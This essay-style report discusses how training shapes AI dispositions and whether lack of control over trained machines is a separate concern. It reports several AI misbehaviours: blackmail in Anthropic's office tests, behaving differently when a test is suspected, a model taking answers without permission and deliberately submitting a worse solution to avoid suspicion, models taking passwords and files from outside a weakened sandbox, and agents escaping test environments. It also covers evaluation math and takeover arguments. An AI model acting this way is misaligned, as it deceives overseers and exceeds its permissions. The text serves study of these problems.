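- A much smaller set, in which the assistant advised *users* on their own ethical dilemmas, did as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

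The first set helped surprisingly little, since its examples were the most like the test. This makes more sense if models learn about the character behind an example as well as the action. Resisting temptation without comment fits many characters, including one who didn't notice the opportunity. If models do learn this way, the improvement at Anthropic and the damage in Betley's experiment may have much the same mechanism.

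According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The zero for Opus 4.5 is therefore much better evidence of a changed disposition than the low rates for the other two models.

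The improvements also survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but its tasks were about avoiding harm and were not the kind most likely to teach a model to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent cheating where the rewards encourage it. They found that more varied safety training helped, which may seem to conflict with the prediction that varied tasks favour reward-seeking. Both could be true, because variety makes narrow tricks less useful, and whether a model then learns to behave well or to please the graders may depend on what the graders reward.

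OpenAI has reported similar results for reinforcement learning aimed at good traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model. The model improved on kinds of task it had not been trained on and became harder to talk into playing a bad character. The effects were much weaker on the other models they tried, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

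AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not used. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, every problem already had a public test, so the list would not have included a disposition that nobody has thought to test for, like the cup-lifting arm's disposition towards hands.

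Anthropic's tests of November 2026 show such gains in its most capable public models. In an enclosed test environment that the company had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 took files and passwords from outside the environment far less often than Mythos 5 had. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it is harder to say how much its behaviour outside tests has improved.

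### When a model suspects a test

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Claude Opus 4's two blackmail rates, 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test and 55% when it wrote that the situation seemed real, reflect a fixed disposition. If the model suspects a test in a share *s* of trials, the researchers will measure a blackmail rate of

6.5% × *s* + 55% × (1 − *s*).

The measured blackmail rate would be about 31% if the model is suspicious half the time, and 11% if it is suspicious nine times out of ten. That is a fall of almost two-thirds, even though the model would still blackmail people just as often when it thought the situation was real.

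Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. If the blackmailing models were continuing a dramatic story, as Kutasov and colleagues think, they might have behaved better in a real office. Some models may also recognise a test and behave as they would have anyway. Researchers need to know how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and they have few chances to observe this in a very suspicious model.

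Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but a model can act on a suspicion it does not write down. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly to avoid this problem, because a capable model might suspect a trap if its instructions stated a grader's preference. In one example they show, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the contrast between user and grader as a test and submitted the code the user preferred. Someone who saw only the code would have concluded that the model was putting the user first.

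They also cite a case from Anthropic's own records. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Do stories about evil machines make models worse?

If a model's idea of an AI assistant comes partly from the text it learned from, its sources include *The Terminator*, HAL 9000, news reports about dangerous AI, and research papers on how a machine might deceive its makers. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a March 2025 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, warned of the "dark irony" of creating evil AI because people had worried that AI would be evil.

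Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and a second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus many generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other. All four models then answered questions that offered a good and a bad course of action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The generated documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

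| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models. But the filter removed about 9% of the documents, including ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about menacing machines, so the second row cannot show how much of the difference is due to fiction. The third row tests bad portrayals more directly. These portrayals made the model slightly worse in the situations they described, and no worse in others. The ordinary text may already have contained so many bad machines that a few more made little difference.

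All four models then went through the same later training in good behaviour. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with the good portrayals chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one with ordinary text. The model that had seen extra bad portrayals also did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But bad portrayals had a lasting effect when the researchers added them near the end of the text-prediction stage.

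These were small models answering two-option questions, and each version came from a single training run. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that such work had not covered the most advanced models, the long reinforcement learning they receive, or realistic agent tasks.

Anthropic's experiments partly address this, because they used Claude models and the office scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the assistant had a name other than Claude, as if training had improved only the Claude character. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with many stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail.

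The headline of a May 2026 news article, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, leaves out the "most likely" in Anthropic's explanation. That qualifier matters because Anthropic added good stories without removing any bad ones, and good stories could improve a model whatever had been wrong with it. Many of the stories that helped showed a character staying calm and setting sensible boundaries in ordinary difficult conversations, so they may have taught good character in general more than they corrected a false idea of AI.

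The main objection is that later training matters much more. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls text prediction a minority influence, and notes that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to show Anthropic's interest in animal rights, an uncommon theme on the internet. This is a good argument against the claim that films determine how a model behaves in general. It is less convincing about the office scenario, where Anthropic thinks later training had left a gap. Stories may have little influence on a model except in situations its later training did not cover, and developers do not know in advance which situations those are.

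Developers could filter the stories out of the training data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains that this "AI villain data" includes research papers and news coverage as well as science fiction. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good portrayals works better than filtering and lowers scores on tests of general ability only slightly, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. In many of these portrayals, the AI considers the harmful option before deciding against it.

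## Is the inability to shape a machine a separate reason for concern?

Developers can influence a machine's dispositions but cannot yet fully determine them. Suppose a company sells a home robot that has passed all its tests and shown no sign that it would hurt people. Some would say there is still a reason for concern, because the robot's dispositions came from a process the company could not fully control. Others reply that the lack of control matters only because it makes harm more likely, so treating it as a separate concern counts the same worry twice.

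The reply is mostly right. Nearly everything alarming about uncontrolled development is a matter of how likely harm is, how bad it could be, and how little anyone knows about either. But the reply leaves out whether anyone can be held accountable for what the machine does.

### Two robots with the same accident rate

A fair test compares machines that pose the same risk of harm. Imagine two robots that are equally likely to knock someone down over their working lives and would do equally serious damage. Engineers wrote the rule that one robot follows when a person is in its way, while the other's behaviour came from training and nobody chose it. Is there any reason to prefer the robot with the written rule?

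Most of the reasons that come to mind are about harm. Engineers can correct a written rule after the first accident, but this helps by preventing later accidents, which the accident figures in the example already include. A buyer might distrust the figure for the trained robot, but that means suspecting that it is actually more dangerous.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, defend a careful version of this view. They argue that what matters is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Control would then be valuable in the way a seat belt is. A carmaker that found another way to make crashes harmless would have no further reason to fit belts.

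Control also doesn't prevent harm when people misuse it. A company that could set a robot's dispositions exactly could make it loyal to a dictator. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes argues that even if the technical problem were easy to solve, there would still be good reasons to worry about an AI takeover, such as competition between developers.

People also want control for reasons other than safety. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) calls for enough control to avoid unreasonable risks, to keep humans responsible, and to give people somewhere to turn when things go wrong. Even if a robot whose dispositions its makers cannot shape is as safe as one whose dispositions they can, there could still be no one responsible for what it does.

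### A thousand copies

A common argument for treating trained systems as a special danger is that all the copies of one system share its flaws. Suppose a company sells 1,000 robots, and each has an independent 2% chance of a mechanical fault. About 20 will be faulty. Now suppose the robots are mechanically perfect but all run copies of one trained system, which has a 2% chance of a bad disposition, such as shoving people who block the way to its charger. The expected number of bad robots is again 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

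| | Independent faults | Copies of one trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bad robots | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that there are none | about 2 in a billion | 98% |
| Usual range | 12 to 29 | none |
| Chance that all 1,000 are bad | practically zero | 2% |

The difference can greatly affect how many injured people get treatment. Suppose every bad robot injures one person on the same day, and the local hospitals can treat 50 people. With independent faults, everyone would almost certainly be treated, but with the copies there is a 2% chance that 950 people would not be, so the expected number of untreated people is 19.

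The example proves that the expected number of failures is not enough to judge a danger. It does not prove that lack of control is a separate reason for concern, because the 19 untreated people are also expected harm. Someone who thinks only harm matters can count them and conclude that the copies are more dangerous.

Programmed machines can share a flaw just as completely as trained ones, so a shared flaw doesn't show that training is to blame. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, Soares explains that the Y2K bug arose because programmers used two digits for the year, which made 2000 look like 1900. The programmers understood their code, but the same flaw still ended up in computers everywhere. If a company trained 1,000 robots separately, their dispositions would vary more, although robots trained on similar data might still share some flaws.

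The 1,000 copies also might not all cause harm at the same time. A robot that shoves people away from its charger can hurt someone only when they stand near the charger, so the first injury might come months before the second, and the company could correct every copy in between. If a citywide power cut triggered the harmful behavior in all the copies at once, the company would have no such warning.

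Training makes more of a difference to where the 2% comes from. A motor manufacturer can get the figure by counting failures in motors it has already sold. The trained system is a single case, even if the company sells 1,000 copies. The company can't look up the chance of a bad disposition in the system's code either, so "2%" mostly reflects how unsure somebody is.

A person who cares only about expected harm can account for this uncertainty too. If the company thinks the chance that a robot is bad is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, the average is 2%, and the expected number of bad robots is still 20.

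However, many people dislike an unknown chance more than a known one with the same average. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black, and the second holds red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, even though they have no reason to think either colour is more common in the second. If this preference is reasonable, ignorance of a machine's dispositions is a reason for caution beyond the expected harm. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is reasonable, and even if it is, people are still being cautious about harm.

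### What a passed test is worth

Testing can partly make up for a lack of control. Suppose 20 of 1,000 different trained systems have a bad disposition. A test that catches a bad disposition 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm will find 18 of the 20. That leaves 2 bad systems among the 982 that pass, or about 0.2%. If the test catches only 30%, it finds 6 and leaves 14 among the 994 that pass, or about 1.4%.

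In general, if a test catches a fraction *d* of bad dispositions, the chance that a system is bad after passing is

0.02 × (1 − *d*) / (0.02 × (1 − *d*) + 0.98).

If *d* is 100%, the answer is zero. A company with such a test could train its systems with almost no idea how they would turn out, discard about one in fifty, and sell the rest without worry. This is good evidence that control matters only as a way of preventing harm, because a perfect test would remove the danger without giving the company any more power to shape what it makes.

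Real companies don't know *d*. If a company thinks its test is equally likely to catch 90% or 30% of bad systems, passing lowers the chance that a system is bad only to about 0.8%. To measure *d*, researchers need systems they already know are bad. They can build some on purpose, but a planted disposition may be easier to find than an unintended one.

More testing helps if the tests fail for different reasons. Ten tests that each catch 30%, and miss independently of one another, would bring the chance down to about 0.06%. If a system that passes one test passes all ten because it recognises tests, the chance stays at 1.4%. A developer who can't look inside the system may find it hard to tell which case applies.

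Lack of control causes harm partly by making safety hard to check. The makers' ignorance makes a machine's disposition hard both to choose and to discover, so harm is more likely than if only one were hard.

### Who answers for the accident?

Suppose the elderly woman's robot knocked her down because of a disposition that nobody chose. Her family wants to know who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no fair answer:

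1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary product, the instructions show who had control. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns can do things that its instructions do not mention and its manufacturer could not have predicted.
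4. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer then had enough control, so it would be unjust to blame either.

Matthias imagines an improved version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that learns to save its battery by galloping and then gallops into a small child. The parents switched the robot on, and the manufacturer gave it the ability to learn, but nobody taught it to gallop. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from "coder" to "creator of software organisms".

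Matthias was thinking particularly of machines that keep learning after someone buys them. The argument is a little weaker for a robot that finished its training at the factory, because the manufacturer had time to test it. But if the tests could not have revealed the disposition, the manufacturer still did not foresee the accident.

An obvious objection is that people can foresee harm without foreseeing the details. A man who fires a gun into the air above a town does not know whom the bullet will hit, but he is still to blame. A company that knows about a 2% chance of a bad disposition is in a somewhat similar position. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistics on the grounds that knowing how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against an error by one of them. This dismissal seems too quick, because blame has never required certainty. Matthias also makes a large concession in another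 footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and deny that there are responsibility gaps, meaning cases where blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. They think every supposed example is either an accident, for which blame is not fitting, or a case where someone is indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but could have stayed sober. The people who designed, built or approved a robot may likewise have had a chance to prevent a harm long before it happened.

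Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a "control gap" remains, meaning that a machine has less of the control needed to act morally than it should have. They think people have a duty to close such gaps, for example through human supervision or safety engineering. The reason for this duty is again harm, because the gaps expose others to unacceptable risk.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues almost the opposite, that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. The argument begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, and blaming him would be unfair. But if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

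On this account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. If a driverless lorry hits someone, those answerable may include the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked it against safety standards, and perhaps the person sitting inside. The difficulty is then practical, because each of them can blame the others.

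These replies make Matthias's gap much smaller. Somebody will usually be to blame for selling a machine too early, and somebody can usually apologise. But the family could know whom to blame and receive an apology without learning why the robot pushes past people.

If the robot follows a written rule, somebody decided how it should treat a person in its way, and the family can ask for the reason and dispute it. The engineers of the trained robot can explain how they trained and tested it, but not why it has this disposition, because nobody had a reason for it. That difference remains even if the two robots are equally dangerous.

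The inability to shape a machine is a modest reason for concern compared with the injury the machine causes, and some remedies partly address it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) notes that some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to bear responsibility for accidents their machines cause. A pledge gives a victim's family somebody to turn to and perhaps some money, but it doesn't explain the accident. It also depends on there being a company to honour it, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that keep running without any human oversight and could become harmful later because they or the world change.

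John Danaher argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. A doctor who has to decide which of two patients gets the last bed may be troubled by that decision for years. Handing it to a machine could be a relief to the doctor, though the patients' families might see it differently.

### Exposing people to something nobody can steer

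Another possible reason is that it is wrong to expose people to a process that nobody can control, even if it never hurts them. Someone who keeps explosives in the cellar, for example, seems to wrong the neighbours even if the explosives never go off.

Explosives are dangerous, so this example does not show whether lack of control is a wrong in itself. A better test compares two drivers who are equally likely to hit a pedestrian. One is careful but has slow reactions. The other is very skilled but takes both hands off the wheel for a few seconds for fun. Many people would say that only the second driver wrongs the pedestrians. But that driver could remove the extra risk by keeping both hands on the wheel, and has no good reason for taking it. People may object to that rather than to the loss of control itself.

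The maker of a vaccine cannot decide who will suffer a rare side effect, but few people think this alone makes vaccination wrong. People ask how large the risk is, whether patients agreed to it, who benefits, and whether the maker could have reduced it.

The same questions apply to a company that releases a trained system. The robot's owner may have agreed to the risk, but her visitors did not. The company may have released the robot when another six months of testing would have made it safer. These complaints would be just as serious if the machine were programmed. Lack of control makes them more likely to apply, since a company that cannot say what its machine will do can't tell people what they are agreeing to.

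### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares give the inability to shape machines a larger role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say AI is grown, not crafted, because its weights come from training and are not chosen by engineers. On the book's website, *Why does gradient descent matter?* describes the result as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a system can end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but whose descendants enjoy sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Someone who had studied only the selection process would have struggled to predict that. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that resembled helpfulness during training but has little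 to do with people once the AI has more options. From this and the argument about instrumental goals, they conclude that a superintelligence would most likely kill everyone.

In this argument, lack of control is a reason to predict that a machine will do harm. Accepting the argument gives someone a very large worry about harm, but not a separate worry about control.

Clara Collier, an editor who is herself worried about advanced AI, doubts that makers' inability to shape a machine adds much to the case for concern. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she points out that Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion about AI's danger in 2006, when he expected people to craft AI by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself, in which case how people built the earlier versions would hardly matter. This does not refute the newer argument, since two different arguments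 can support one conclusion, but it is a fair reason to ask what evidence would have changed his mind.

Collier also thinks growing may be safer than crafting in one respect, because today's systems grow out of human writing and their motives are usually easy to understand when they misbehave. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, and chatbots that flatter their users do so because flattery keeps people coming back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a motive any student can understand, wanting to know how the grader works, but that did not make them safe.

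Robin Hanson, an economist, objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the same argument would make human descendants a menace, since they too will change in ways nobody can predict, through culture if not through genes, and will be far more numerous and powerful than people today. Some reply that AI changes faster, but Hanson thinks culture also changes fairly quickly. He also doubts that people must exert all their influence early, because they could keep responding to machines' behaviour for a long time.

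A reader replied to Hanson that most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine, but an engineer who knows what she is doing can still change the design. Similarly, the reader argued, deliberate change by people who care about the result is much safer than drift. That seems right, and it shifts the dispute to how deliberate AI training is. *The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that researchers choose a network's structure and training goal with some insight, but can only understand afterwards what kind of solution training has found.

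Calling a model "grown" can also suggest that its developers know less about it than they do. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* compares developers to gardeners, who choose the soil, the seeds and the water but do not control the growth. Developers know what they trained a model to do and every calculation it performs, but they often can't explain why it picked up other abilities along the way, or which of its numbers produce them. This ignorance may not be permanent. The company Goodfire hopes to use tools for examining a network's insides to steer what it learns from each piece of data, though this is still mostly a plan.

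### Children, dogs and companies

Parents cannot determine what sort of people their children become, but hardly anyone thinks this makes having children reckless. Dog owners and company founders are in a similar position. If lack of control were by itself a serious reason for concern, it should also count against having children, owning dogs and founding companies. According to *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Belrose and Pope even think that raising children and training pets "seem much harder than training a friendly AI".

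In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that kindness and lectures work on a child because human brains already respond to them in particular ways. Human nature also limits how much teaching can change people, which is why the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man" failed. An AI has no such nature for its teachers to work with, or to limit what a bad teacher can do.

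As Collier suggests, human writing may give an AI some of what biology does not. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. But an AI that drove a real car in imitation of a drunk driver would be as dangerous as one, and an AI that reliably imitated a kind person would be about as safe as a kind person. The worry is that it might not keep up the imitation in situations unlike any in its training.

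Developers also have less experience to draw on than parents or dog breeders. A mother can't predict how her son will turn out, but she knows roughly what to expect because people have always raised children. Breeders know almost as much about dogs. Developers have only a few years' experience with systems like today's, and each new generation of models differs from the last. However, they can put one model through 10,000 staged situations, change a single thing in its training and start again. No parent can do that, and it lets developers learn much faster, though mostly about models they will soon replace.

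Children are also weak, and a toddler in a rage would be terrifying if he were three metres tall. In *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a parent describes struggling to keep their ten-year-olds in line despite being much smarter and more powerful than the children, and notes that advanced AI systems would be smarter, faster and more numerous than us. People can limit a machine's power, for example by giving a home robot arms too weak to hurt anyone. Limits on software are less reliable, as OpenAI found when its agents got out of their test environment.

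Companies and governments are a better comparison, because they are powerful and no single person decides how they behave. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that institutions act through members such as teachers and police officers, whereas a fully autonomous machine has no operators. A police officer can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. People also check institutions through elections, audits and lawsuits rather than simply trusting them. The comparison suggests that societies can live with powerful things they cannot fully shape, but only with a lot of checking.

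The most important difference between robots and children may be that robots can be copied. If a couple's daughter turns out cruel, she is only one person, and any grandchildren are decades away. A company can sell 1,000 robots with the same bad disposition in a morning, though it can correct them all just as quickly if it finds out in time.

One way to find out whether a robot model has a bad disposition is to sell only a few at first. Suppose the disposition has a 5% chance of appearing in any one home within a year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once that year is about 40% with ten robots (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and more than 99% with 100. This works much less well for a disposition that appears only in an unusual emergency, such as a fire, because a hundred homes may easily go a year without one.
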